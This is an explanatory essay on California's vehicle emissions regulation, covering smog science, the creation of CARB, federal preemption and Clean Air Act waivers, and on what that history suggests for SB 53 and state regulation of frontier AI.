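# California's vehicle emissions rules as a precedent for state regulation of frontier AI

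## Vehicle emission standards, federal preemption and the question for AI

California set the country's first limits on pollution from new cars in the 1960s and has set its own ever since. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), a state agency, writes the limits, tests vehicles against them and enforces them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the limits for the rest of the country. Federal law bars other states from writing their own standards, and California needs a waiver from EPA to do so. It had obtained more than 100 waivers by 2025. Other states have copied California's standards, and the federal government and carmakers have often followed them.

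In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first US state law aimed at the safety of the most powerful AI systems. Both supporters and critics expect the law to spread across the country, and at least one supporter has cited California's car standards as the precedent. Judging that precedent requires some knowledge of engineering and constitutional law.

### What an emission standard is

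An emission standard for a car sets a numerical limit on the mass of a specific pollutant that the car may emit per mile on a prescribed test. EPA's *California Certification Exhaust Emission Standards for Light-Duty Vehicles* (2000) lists a limit of 4.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile for one class of light truck in the "low-emission" category and 2.2 grams for the same class in the "ultra-low-emission" category. Each pollutant has its own limit, so a truck can meet the standard for carbon monoxide and fail the one for nitrogen oxides. For a zero-emission vehicle, every limit is zero.

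A car pollutes more with a cold engine than a warm one, and more under hard acceleration than at a steady speed, so a grams-per-mile figure means little unless the driving conditions are fixed. Testers therefore run the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and follow a schedule that sets the speed for each second. EPA's *Dynamometer Drive Schedules* describes the main schedule, the Federal Test Procedure. It consists of a simulated city drive, a ten-minute pause, and the first 505 seconds of the drive again, so the result covers both a cold start and a warm one.

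The driving schedule used to test a car matters as much as the numerical emission limit. EPA's *Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1996) added a supplemental test because the existing one poorly represented fast and aggressive driving and the use of air conditioning. Until then, a car that passed in the laboratory could legally exceed its limit on a motorway in hot weather. California accordingly sets limits and test procedures together, and its current rules, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, refer carmakers to a single document for both.

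According to CARB's *New Vehicle and Engine Certification*, a company may sell a vehicle in California only after CARB has reviewed it and issued an approval called an Executive Order. CARB can therefore block a model that exceeds the emission limit before any customer buys it, and nobody has to prove in court that the exhaust made a particular person ill. Carmakers do argue that the 2.2-gram limit is wrong, but it is much harder for them to dispute what a truck emitted in the roller test.

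### How a state may regulate a national industry

US states can protect their residents' health without federal permission. In 1959, before Congress had legislated on car exhaust, California's legislature acted on its own authority and told the state's public health director to set exhaust limits by February 1960. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) quotes the statute, which also covered preventing "irritation to the senses". The federal Clean Air Act preserves states' power to protect health from most sources of pollution. As the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) explains, Congress left regulation of factories and other fixed sources largely to the states but made an exception for new vehicles.

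That exception is a case of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". When Congress writes the displacement into a statute, as it did for cars, lawyers call it express preemption. Under section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act, which dates from 1967, no state may "adopt or attempt to enforce" its own emission standard for new motor vehicles or require its own emissions approval before their first sale. So Ohio may not set a carbon monoxide limit for new trucks, whether stricter or looser than EPA's, or run its own certification scheme. It may still regulate how people use the trucks already on its roads.

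Congress worried that carmakers would face different emissions rules in different states. The National Research Council quotes James Quigley, a federal health official, who told a Senate hearing in 1965 that if you made cars and faced different rules from Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania, you "would go out of your mind". Two years later the manufacturers asked for a single national standard, and a House report agreed that they needed clear and consistent answers because they settle designs long before production. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made much the same argument about AI at a panel on 1 December 2026, when he called for one consistent standard across all 50 states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

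Congress can also displace state law without saying so, which courts call implied preemption. There are two kinds, and both require some existing federal law. In field preemption, federal rules cover a subject so fully that they leave no room for state ones. If EPA regulated every detail of engine design, a state rule on spark plugs might be preempted even if no federal rule mentioned spark plugs. In conflict preemption, the state rule is displaced because it conflicts with a federal one. If a federal regulation required a red warning light for engine faults and a state required an amber light instead, no carmaker could obey both, and the state rule would be preempted.

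Under floor preemption, a federal standard overrides weaker state rules but allows stricter ones. If the federal floor were 4.4 grams of carbon monoxide, a state could keep a limit of 2.2 grams but not one of 6 grams. Section 209(a) instead preempts state standards whether they are stricter or weaker than the federal ones, so California needs a waiver to be stricter than EPA.

Even where Congress has passed no law, the dormant Commerce Clause also limits what states can do. Courts infer this doctrine from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce, and it bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it excessively. A tax only on cars built in other states would plainly violate it, but a single emissions limit for every car sold in the state, wherever it was built, would be much easier to defend. A challenger could still argue that the cost to the industry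 outweighs the benefit to residents. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) named the doctrine as a risk for any far-reaching California AI law. Because the doctrine protects Congress's own power, Congress can lift it, and a state with explicit federal permission faces little risk from it. Federal authorization therefore largely protects California's car standards from this challenge, as well as lifting the ban in section 209(a).

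### The California effect and its channels

The California effect occurs when a large jurisdiction's strict rule spreads beyond its borders because firms or other governments adopt it. The term covers three different processes, and people often use it without specifying which one they mean.

A carmaker that has to build a cleaner engine for California can put that engine in every car it sells, without any other government acting. It has reason to do so when running two production lines costs more than using the cleaner engine everywhere. Moving its head office to Texas would not exempt the carmaker, because the rule applies to cars sold in California. For much of the history, though, carmakers found it worthwhile to build a separate, cleaner car for California. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, its conference committee assumed that manufacturers built two products, one for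 California and a "49-state Federal vehicle."

Since 1977, section 177 of the Clean Air Act has let other states adopt California's vehicle standards, provided that theirs are identical. The Congressional Research Service counted 17 states and the District of Columbia that had adopted at least some of the standards by 2025. California estimates that it and these states accounted for more than 40 percent of new light-duty vehicle registrations in 2023 and 25 percent of new heavy-duty registrations. As more states adopt the standards, carmakers have less to gain from building a separate, dirtier model, because they can sell it in less of the country.

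Finally, the federal government may adopt the state's rule for the whole country. Supporters of California's exemption had this in mind from the start. In 1967 Senator George Murphy told his colleagues that the state could "act as a testing agent for various types of control", to the benefit of the whole country. A strong state law can also hinder a national one. The 2024 Brookings article cites the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, which Californians in Congress resisted because they feared it would protect their constituents less than the state's existing privacy law. Their resistance and a partisan dispute over whether to exempt the California law from preemption stalled the bill until the session ended.

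### The claim about frontier AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 53 counts a model as frontier if its training, including later modifications, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Wharton, *SB 53*). Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before releasing it and must notify the state of serious safety incidents. Developers above the revenue threshold must also publish a safety plan each year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reported that no models met the computing threshold at first, while the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had already passed it. The Carnegie figure is more credible because it rests on analysts' estimates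 for particular companies' models, and Brookings gives no such estimates. The law covers few companies on either account, and Brookings expected the number to be five to eight.

Unlike an emission limit, the 10^26 threshold determines which companies the law covers. It does not measure how dangerous a model is. The Carnegie Endowment points to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which fall below the threshold even though US government testers found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

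No federal statute regulates the safety of frontier models as of early December 2026. The main attempts to override state AI laws in the preceding year were an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several proposals on frontier safety, all still pending or yet to be introduced. The FRONTIER Act, among the most developed, would require audits and incident reports from developers above the same 10^26 threshold. It was introduced and sent to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The original text would have barred states from placing new duties of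 that kind on developers. By late November, one of its two lead sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to displace only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). The speakers at the December panel disagreed about much, but none of them predicted a comprehensive statute within a year.

Congress has enacted no counterpart to section 209(a) for AI, so California needed no waiver to pass SB 53. It relied on the same general authority it had used for its 1959 exhaust law. But SB 53 lacks the protection that federal permission brings. Developers or the federal government could sue now under the dormant Commerce Clause, and Congress could preempt the law later.

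Among SB 53's supporters, Jon Iwry, a fellow at Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, draws the comparison with cars most directly. He argues that California's vehicle standards and its privacy law "effectively became national benchmarks" and that SB 53 puts the state in a position to do the same for AI, perhaps overseas as well. Brookings reaches a similar conclusion, but its only parallel is the privacy law. It argues that most large developers operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states, so the law "effectively establishes a national compliance standard". This argument depends on firms adopting one design nationwide, and of the ways a state's rules can spread, that is the one the car precedent supports least.

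Others expect governments to spread California's AI rules. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Tran's *Governing Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that it could become the basis of a national framework. Early evidence on whether other states will copy it is mixed. A Utah bill, HB 286, used the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Section 177 gives states a legal right to copy California's car rules. Utah's legislators did not need such a right to copy SB 53's thresholds, but the White House letter helped stop their bill.

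The R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, published while SB 53 was still a bill, opposes it from a free-market position. It warns that the "California effect" has reached AI, that a single legislature would end up setting national policy, and that compliance costs would crush small companies, and it calls on Congress to step in. The concern about small companies applies less to SB 53 as enacted, with its 10^26 threshold and its revenue threshold, than to the nearly 50 AI bills pending in Sacramento when the paper appeared. Those thresholds do not address the objection to one state deciding for all.

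R Street and Wharton disagree about whether the spread of California's rule would be good. Both accept that it will spread, but neither explains why the car standards spread or how often they failed to. CARB could measure emissions on a set of rollers and keep a car off the market. It also had a market that no carmaker wanted to give up and a permission from Congress that no AI regulator has. Which of these advantages made its rules work, and which does California have for frontier AI?

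## Smog research and the building of a technical agency

CARB's ability to measure came before its power over carmakers. Chemists in Los Angeles worked out in the early 1950s how car exhaust turns into smog, more than ten years before California could stop the sale of a car that polluted too much. Local officials already had a good deal of power over other polluters and had begun to use it in 1947, before anyone knew where the smog came from, but the smog got worse.

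### Regulating smog without knowing its cause

Los Angeles sits in a basin where a layer of warm air often traps pollution in the cooler air below. Nearly 3 million people lived there by 1940. The *Final Report* (1961) of the Air Pollution Foundation, a research body that local businesses financed from 1953, describes the early history of the smog. During the Second World War, residents complained of stinging eyes, and most of the complaints led back to a plant that made butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The complaints continued after the plant enclosed its leaking equipment, and even after it closed. By 1944 smog was damaging crops across the basin.

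In 1946 the *Los Angeles Times* sponsored a study by Raymond Tucker, who had led the clean-up of St. Louis. The city and the county had different smoke rules at the time, and Tucker concluded that the authorities would have to work together. The legislature responded in 1947 by allowing every county to form an air pollution control district, and that October Los Angeles County opened the first in the country. The district required a permit for any equipment that might pollute the air. It limited smoke, dust, fumes and sulfur dioxide, and regulated petroleum storage.

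Industry cut its emissions a great deal over the next six years, with no visible effect on the smog. During five days of heavy smog in the autumn of 1953, office workers walked off the job and the vice-mayor of Pasadena talked about suing every oil refinery in Southern California. A group of University of California scientists suggested that people might have to leave parts of the region. The district had legal powers, inspectors and a permit system, but it had used them against the pollutants that had troubled older industrial cities.

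### Haagen-Smit's experiments

Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in Pasadena, approached smog as a problem in chemical analysis. In an early paper, *The Air Pollution Problem In Los Angeles* (Haagen-Smit, 1950), he wrote that sunlight was helping to oxidize organic material in the air, and that the reaction produced fine particles that irritated the eyes and cut visibility. Over the next four years he tested the idea in the laboratory.

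In *The Control of Air Pollution in Los Angeles* (December 1954), Haagen-Smit reported that the most distinctive property of the city's smog was its strong oxidizing effect. When he bubbled a few litres of smoggy air through a colourless solution of potassium iodide, the solution changed colour. Daily readings in Pasadena rose shortly after sunrise, peaked most often between one and two in the afternoon and fell almost to nothing at night, which suggested that sunlight drove the process. He used strips of standard rubber as a simple test for ozone, a reactive form of oxygen that cracks rubber. The first cracks appeared after about four minutes in severe smog and after an hour or more on a clear day. Ozone reached 0.5 parts per million, about twenty times the level in country air.

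He then made ozone by putting known amounts of hydrocarbons (the compounds of carbon and hydrogen that make up gasoline) and nitrogen dioxide under artificial light. With 3 ppm of one hydrocarbon, ozone appeared only after he added a small amount of nitrogen dioxide. It peaked at about 2 ppm of nitrogen dioxide and nearly vanished at 5 ppm. Los Angeles air on smoggy days held 1 to 2 ppm of hydrocarbons and 0.4 to 0.8 ppm of nitrogen dioxide, within the range where ozone formed. When he exposed plants to the products of gasoline and nitrogen dioxide, their leaves showed the same injuries that local farmers reported, which differed from those that sulfur dioxide causes.

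A 1962 account in Caltech's *Fifty Years of Clearing the Skies* describes how chemists then thought smog formed. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a free oxygen atom, which attacks organic material. The reactions that follow yield ozone and a mixture of irritants. Neither hydrocarbons nor nitrogen oxides would attract much notice alone.

Car exhaust contains both hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. The exhaust of a cruising car contained about 600 ppm of each, so diluting it with 600 parts of air left about 1 ppm of each, enough to form ozone. *Automobile Exhaust and Ozone Formation* (Haagen-Smit and Fox, 1955) confirmed this with real exhaust. Exhaust from cruising and accelerating engines formed ozone under light, while exhaust from idling and slowing engines did so only after Haagen-Smit and Fox added nitrogen dioxide. City traffic mixes all four kinds, and Haagen-Smit's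 calculations showed that the mixture behaved like cruising exhaust.

The experiments also made it possible to predict the effect of cutting emissions. At the concentrations found in city air, the amount of ozone formed was proportional to the hydrocarbon concentration multiplied by the nitrogen dioxide concentration, so a 20 percent rise in both meant 44 percent more ozone. Eyes began to sting at about 0.1 ppm of ozone. To stay just below that level, the city would need to halve hydrocarbons from 2 ppm if nitrogen dioxide was at 0.4 ppm, or cut them by 75 percent if it was at 0.8 ppm. No one yet had a satisfactory way to remove nitrogen oxides, so controls would have to start with hydrocarbons.

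This arithmetic also showed why the district's campaign had disappointed people. Haagen-Smit estimated that controls were already capturing 400 tons of the oil industry's hydrocarbons a day and that about 250 tons still escaped. He put emissions from cars at about 1,000 tons a day, and the district did not regulate their exhaust.

### The dispute and how it ended

Oil companies had a direct interest in the question because refineries were the obvious suspects. Since the late 1940s their trade body, the Western Oil and Gas Association, had paid the Stanford Research Institute, a contract laboratory, to study smog, and scientists there were among those who doubted Haagen-Smit's theory. One issue was whether the ozone might come from somewhere else, such as the upper atmosphere. In response, Haagen-Smit calculated that the basin held about 500 tons of ozone during severe smog. Ozone breaks down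 continually, so several thousand tons had to be forming in the air each day, far more than factories or electrical discharges could release. The layer of warm air that trapped the smog also kept out ozone from above.

The Air Pollution Foundation treated the matter as unsettled when it began work in 1954, and it paid for independent tests. It hired the Armour Research Foundation in Chicago to repeat and extend Haagen-Smit's experiments, with his full cooperation, and the results supported his findings. It commissioned the Stanford Research Institute itself to build a smog chamber, a sealed vessel for exposing measured mixtures of gases to light. Experiments there in 1955 showed that ozone and the eye irritant formed only with sunlight. A survey of the basin's air in the autumn of 1954 employed 305 people, produced more than 100,000 measurements and cost over $400,000. It confirmed that smog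 formed by reactions in sunlight and that its sources were spread across the basin.

Another team traced more than 1,000 wind paths to places with bad smog. On nearly half of the smoggy days, the air reaching downtown had come over the San Gabriel Mountains, and on about a quarter it had come from the west coast. Neither route passed near a refinery, but most of the paths crossed heavy traffic. The foundation also had outside engineers audit the refineries, whose losses the district and the oil companies were angrily disputing. The auditors put the losses at 250 tons a day, which was about midway between the two sides' figures and matched the estimate Haagen-Smit had published.

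The foundation's conclusions call for some caution. County officials accused it in 1958 of being "an oil company-supported institution", and a finding that cars were to blame suited the oil companies well. It also opposed two district rules that would have restricted fuel oil and the composition of gasoline, arguing that the science did not support them. Neither the finding nor the opposition proves bias, and papers by the US Bureau of Mines later supported its view of the gasoline rule, at least in part.

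The carmakers' concession is better evidence, since it ran against their interest. In May 1956 members of a subcommittee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association visited the chamber in California and another in Kansas City, where the treated exhaust irritated their eyes. In Detroit that August, the subcommittee accepted that exhaust produced smog and was a "major" contributor to it, but reserved judgment on whether it was the principal one. By the end of the year the foundation had concluded that it was, attributing three-quarters of the hydrocarbons and two-thirds of the nitrogen oxides in the air to vehicles.

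The argument over the basic cause of smog lasted roughly from 1950 to 1956, and measurements kept changing the details after that. The district's early figures had implied that cars gave off 62 percent of their hydrocarbons while slowing down, and the car industry developed devices to cut fuel then. Later tests put the share below 25 percent, and interest in the devices faded.

### From county rules to a state board

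A county could do little about cars that crossed its borders every day. In 1959 Los Angeles officials took the problem to the legislature, where some people wanted to require carmakers to install devices that nobody had invented yet. Legislators refused and instead told the state's public health director to set standards for clean air and limits on exhaust.

On 4 December 1959, the director recommended limiting exhaust to 275 ppm of hydrocarbons and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide, averaged over a typical drive. He had worked backwards from how clean the air should be and estimated that this required cutting hydrocarbons by 80 percent and carbon monoxide by 60 percent. The hydrocarbon figure was close to Haagen-Smit's 75 percent. Carbon monoxide plays no part in smog, but it interferes with the blood's ability to carry oxygen. Including it in the limits forced inventors to abandon some catalysts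 that removed only the hydrocarbons most responsible for smog.

These limits did not yet require anyone to act. In April 1960 the legislature created a 13-member Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board, appointed by the governor. The board's main job was to test control devices, and the law tied requirements for drivers and carmakers to its approvals.

Any company could submit a device to the board, whether or not it made cars. The board tested each device against the exhaust limits and its own additional criteria, and certified those that passed. One year after the board had certified at least two devices, no one could register a new vehicle in California without a certified device on it. A used car had to have one when it changed owners, though areas without smog could obtain an exemption from this requirement.

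The legislature faced a problem in 1959 because carmakers knew far more than the state about what their engines could do and could always say that the equipment was not ready. A fixed deadline might have been impossible to meet, and letting the industry choose the date would have rewarded delay. The 1960 law instead let any two outside firms set the date by building equipment that worked. Requiring two approvals also meant that carmakers would not depend on one supplier.

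The law relied on outside inventors, and their early record was poor. In 1954 and 1955 the Air Pollution Foundation tested catalytic mufflers from the chemist Eugene Houdry's company. A muffler for leaded gasoline, the normal fuel, failed before 5,000 miles, and one of the two types for unleaded fuel also failed. After visiting 25 industrial laboratories in 1959, the foundation's staff and consultants were confident that at least three effective devices would exist by the end of 1960, but their prediction was off by more than three years.

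The state had its first success with a simpler problem, crankcase emissions. In January 1960 General Motors engineers reported that gases leaking past the pistons into the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft, sometimes carried about as many hydrocarbons as the exhaust. The foundation had five cars tested and found that 24 percent of their hydrocarbon emissions came from the crankcase and 70 percent from the exhaust. A hose and a valve that fed the gases back into the engine solved most of the problem. According to the National Research Council, California required crankcase controls in 1961, and they reached cars from the 1963 model year. The federal requirement came five years later.

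Exhaust controls took longer. By early 1964 the carmakers were telling the state that they could not fit them before the 1967 model year. In June the board certified four devices, all from independent suppliers. Certification started a one-year deadline, so the requirement would apply to the 1966 models. Within about two months the carmakers announced that they would have their own equipment ready for 1966. The National Research Council records that the 1966 cars met the standard with leaner carburettors, air pumps and changes to ignition timing. The independent firms' devices never went into mass use.

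The approvals showed that the carmakers could move a year faster when the alternative was buying a competitor's part. They did not prove that the carmakers had been lying, since the suppliers' devices might have turned out expensive or fragile on millions of cars. The US Justice Department later accused the carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls, and they settled in 1969 without a trial. The episode probably discouraged the suppliers, who had triggered the mandate but gained almost no sales from it.

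Air quality improved less than the health department had planned. The 1966 limits were equivalent to 4.3 grams of hydrocarbons and 44 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, about half the 8.7 and 90 grams that an uncontrolled car emitted. The federal government adopted similar limits for 1968 models.

In 1967 the legislature merged the board with the health department's air pollution staff to form CARB, and Haagen-Smit became its first chair when it started work in 1968. When Congress barred other states from setting vehicle emissions standards, also in 1967, California had seven years of experience testing emission control devices.

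### What the expertise consists of

CARB tested vehicles for decades at a laboratory in El Monte, east of Los Angeles, which it named after Haagen-Smit. It moved the work to a larger site in Riverside in 2021. CARB's engineers use the laboratory to check the results that carmakers submit and to test new equipment before the board sets a limit. The National Research Council found that CARB and EPA both did this kind of testing with their own staff as well as with contractors. A regulator without a laboratory would have to rely on the industry's claims about what is feasible, as California did before 1960.

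Its second resource is a set of models that connect cars to air quality. The modellers estimate a region's carrying capacity, which is how much pollution its air can take before it breaches the health standard. CARB's 2004 estimates put this at 840 tons a day of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides combined for the Los Angeles basin, or 36 pounds per person per year for its 16.9 million people. Houston's air could take 181 pounds per person. The agency can use such figures to work out how large a total reduction it needs, but they are not enough to determine how clean a car must be, because factories, paints and lorries share the allowance.

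The board that votes on the rules had 11 members when the National Research Council described it in 2006. The governor appointed them with the state senate's approval. Five seats were reserved for members of regional air district boards. One seat each went to an expert in automotive engineering or a related field, in medicine or health effects, and in air pollution control, and another to someone with expertise in agriculture, science or law. The last two could go to any member of the public. This mix guarantees that an engineer and a health specialist take part in each decision, though they cannot outvote the others. The chair worked full-time, and the board met about 15 times a year between 2000 and 2004.

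CARB staff begin work on a new standard by reading the technical literature and talking to companies that develop control equipment. If management decides to go ahead, the staff may run their own tests and meet the firms that the rule would affect. They then hold public workshops, draft the rule with its deadlines and enforcement provisions, estimate its cost and send the work to the University of California for peer review. CARB publishes the proposal at least 45 days before a hearing, where the board questions the staff, listens to testimony and votes in public. The board can also change the rule or put off the decision. Staff must answer every comment in writing, and a separate state office checks that the rule complies with the law. A carmaker that thinks a limit is impossible therefore has several chances to make its technical case before the rule takes effect.

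The Los Angeles County district's budget grew from $1.01 million in the fiscal year 1953–54, when the public was angriest, to $4.07 million four years later. In 1958 the Air Pollution Foundation told the county that some of the proposed research repeated finished work and that it should cut $650,000, but the county kept the budget essentially as it was. By 2004–05 CARB alone had $130 million. Including the regional districts, California spent about $550 million a year on managing air quality, while EPA's entire air programme cost about $660 million. California had an eighth of the country's people. These figures cover far more than cars, so they reflect the size of the whole system rather than that of the vehicle programme.

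### The 2006 outside review

In a report accompanying EPA's funding for fiscal year 2003, Congress asked for an independent study of how states set their own vehicle standards. The National Research Council, which advises the federal government on scientific questions, convened a committee that compared CARB's methods with EPA's, and published the findings in March 2006.

The committee found that the two agencies worked in much the same way. Both judged whether a limit was technically feasible, estimated engineering costs, and revised their methods as their models improved. It concluded that California's programme had been "beneficial overall" for air quality and that the state should keep its leading role. EPOnline's *Government Study Finds California's Emissions Standards Scientifically Sound*, a trade-press report from that month, described the basis of California's role as "scientifically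 valid". The committee's own summary is more limited. It endorses the programme and describes the methods as comparable to EPA's, but it does not certify the science behind each standard.

The committee also found that California had usually moved before EPA on cars and small gasoline engines, while EPA had usually moved first on heavy diesel lorries and off-road diesel machinery. CARB could correct itself faster because its board could amend a standard when technology or the market changed, whereas EPA had historically written or revised vehicle standards only when Congress directed or authorized it to. The committee counted the attempt to bring electric cars into widespread use in the 1990s among California's failures, but it saw some value in having one state rather than the whole country bear that risk.

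The committee's criticisms mostly concerned costs. CARB counted the cost of a rule only within California, although other states often copied its rules. Large states such as New York and Massachusetts tended to make their own estimates, but others relied on analyses by outside groups. The committee also thought that single-figure estimates looked more precise than they were, because companies often met a standard with technology other than the one the regulator had assumed, as they had in 1966, and it recommended publishing a range. It called for a full study of what separate state standards cost, and for CARB and EPA to remove pointless differences between their certification procedures.

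Federal rules required EPA to put a monetary value on the health gains from a major standard, but CARB did not estimate health gains for each of its rules. It reasoned that its standards served to meet federal air quality limits, whose health benefits EPA had already assessed. That reasoning was defensible, but without the estimates there was no simple way to tell whether a particular rule was worth its cost. The committee asked both agencies to estimate, where possible, how each new rule would affect air quality.

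How long CARB took to reach this standing depends on which events mark the start and end. Congress accepted California as a pioneer in 1967, 20 years after the Los Angeles district opened and 17 years after Haagen-Smit first attributed smog to sunlight and organic vapours. The formal outside comparison with EPA came in 2006, 39 years later.

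## The 1967 waiver and the right of other states to copy California

Congress first legislated on car exhaust in 1965, when it authorized the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) to set national limits but did not forbid states to set their own. In *Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979), a case about a later California rule, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit wrote that states "generally felt free to adopt regulations" after 1965, and that several did. California was already applying its exhaust limits to 1966 models. When Congress returned to the subject in 1967, carmakers faced the possibility of 51 sets of requirements, one from each state and one from the federal government.

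### The bargain

HEW backed the carmakers' request for a single national standard. Dean Coston, the department's deputy undersecretary, testified that differing state standards would cause confusion and asked Congress to preempt them explicitly. The states wanted to keep their traditional role in regulating vehicles. The Senate bill as introduced had no preemption clause, but preemption soon dominated the debate. According to the National Research Council, early discussions favored banning separate standards in all 50 states, including California.

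California's members of Congress persuaded their colleagues to let the state keep setting its own limits, arguing first from its smog. The Senate committee's report concluded that in 15 years of debate "only the State of California has demonstrated compelling and extraordinary circumstances" that might call for stricter limits than the nation's, though it allowed that this might change. The committee also credited the state's "pioneering efforts" and called its programme "already excellent". Representative John Moss added that California offered "a unique laboratory" whose control devices the whole country could use, and Senator George Murphy made a similar point about the state as a testing agent.

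These reasons can justify different laws. An exception based on smog should lapse once California's air is no worse than that of other states, but one based on the value of experiments would depend little on air quality. Congress made smog part of the test for a waiver and recognized California's early start through an eligibility date, but it did not require that California's experiments still be useful to other states.

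The carmakers got a limit on how far the exception could go. The Senate committee reasoned in its report that an industry "confronted with only one potential variation" could keep disruption and costs down. The committee knew that the variation would still impose costs, and acknowledged that California's experiments might "require new control systems and design".

### Section 209, clause by clause

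The general ban in subsection (a) also applies to "any political subdivision" of a state, so Los Angeles County, whose smog had prompted the effort, could not set its own car standards.

Subsection (b) directs the federal administrator to lift the ban, "after notice and opportunity for public hearing", for any state that had adopted emission standards for new vehicles before 30 March 1966. HEW held this power until 1970, when Congress transferred it to EPA. The text does not name California, but the deadline had passed more than a year before Congress acted, so no other state could still qualify by adopting standards. Standards for crankcase emissions did not count, and only California had final exhaust standards by the deadline.

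California must determine that its standards protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. EPA must then grant the waiver unless it finds one of three problems, as EPA (2022) acknowledged when it restored a waiver for greenhouse-gas and zero-emission rules.

California must determine that its standards, taken together, are at least as protective as federal ones. EPA must refuse the waiver if that determination is "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal phrase for a decision without a reasoned basis. EPA reviews California's grounds for the determination and does not redo the comparison itself.

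The EPA must also refuse a waiver if California "does not need such State standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions". This wording comes almost directly from the Senate's 1967 finding about smog. It has since caused the most disputes, mainly over greenhouse gases.

Finally, EPA must refuse a waiver if the standards and their enforcement procedures are inconsistent with section 202(a) of the Act, which governs EPA's own vehicle standards. That section requires EPA to consider whether the technology is feasible, what it costs and how much time manufacturers need. California may therefore demand equipment that no one yet sells, but it has to give manufacturers a realistic chance to develop it.

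Another clause, quoted in *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, treats a car that meets California's standards under a waiver as meeting the federal standards. Without this clause, a car that met California's standards could still break federal law if one of California's limits was looser than EPA's. Looser California limits became a practical possibility in 1977.

### Judging the package instead of each limit

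Under the 1967 text, each California standard had to be at least as protective as its federal counterpart. This safeguard made sense while engineers could cut every pollutant at once, but a measure that lowers one pollutant can raise another.

Suppose the federal limits were 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 2.0 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. California wants to cut nitrogen oxides to 1.0 gram, but the only engines that can do it emit 7 grams of carbon monoxide. Under the 1967 rule, the state would have to give up the stricter nitrogen-oxide limit, even though nitrogen oxides form smog and carbon monoxide does not.

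In 1977 Congress changed the law so that California's standards need only be as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate". California could now accept more carbon monoxide in exchange for less smog if it had reason to think its residents would be better off. The National Research Council quotes the House committee's explanation that the state should be able "to weigh the degree of health hazards from various pollutants".

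The same committee wanted California to have "the broadest possible discretion" in protecting its citizens. When reviewing such a choice, EPA was "not to overturn California's judgment lightly" or substitute its own. To deny a waiver, the agency would need "clear and compelling evidence" that California had acted unreasonably in weighing the risks of different pollutants, given its air, terrain and climate.

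Section 209 contains none of these instructions. A committee report explains what legislators meant by a law, but it does not bind an agency as the law does. The report's influence depended on how EPA and the courts used it, and in 1979 an appeals court relied on it considerably.

### The 1979 ruling on maintenance rules

The case concerned spark plugs and service schedules. In November 1976 CARB's staff reported that cars on the road were polluting more than their certification tests had predicted, partly because owners neglected maintenance. In May 1977 the board limited the maintenance carmakers could require in their instructions to buyers. Carmakers would have to fit longer-lasting parts because they could no longer rely on frequent servicing.

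EPA granted a waiver in July 1978. Carmakers sued, as did companies that made and fitted replacement parts, which stood to lose business.

The challengers argued that California could regulate new cars but not how owners maintained them, because Congress had covered warranties and maintenance in detail elsewhere in the Act. The court replied that Congress had covered emission limits and certification in just as much detail, so if detailed federal rules put a subject beyond the waiver, EPA would have nothing left to waive. The court also thought that separating new cars from their maintenance made little practical sense, since a new car pollutes only once someone drives it. It concluded that EPA's power to lift the ban covered every state rule that the ban did.

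The next dispute was over how much EPA had to examine. EPA distinguished standards, which are the numerical limits, from enforcement procedures, which help ensure that cars meet them. The maintenance rules were a procedure attached to standards that already had a waiver, so EPA asked whether the rules were so lax that they undermined those standards, and whether manufacturers could comply. It did not ask whether California needed each maintenance rule because of its smog. The D.C. Circuit accepted this approach and observed that no atmospheric condition could justify a particular spark plug change. If EPA could refuse on that basis, it would probably never grant a contested waiver.

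The challengers also claimed that the rules infringed free speech and due process and harmed competition in the parts trade. The court held that EPA did not have to decide the constitutional claims, which the challengers could bring to court, and had no general duty to weigh antitrust objections. It wrote that an agency has no licence to consider "whatever suits its or someone else's fancy".

The ruling placed the burden of persuasion on those opposing a waiver. The State of California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a later waiver dispute, relies on this passage and on the court's description of EPA's role as "modest in scope".

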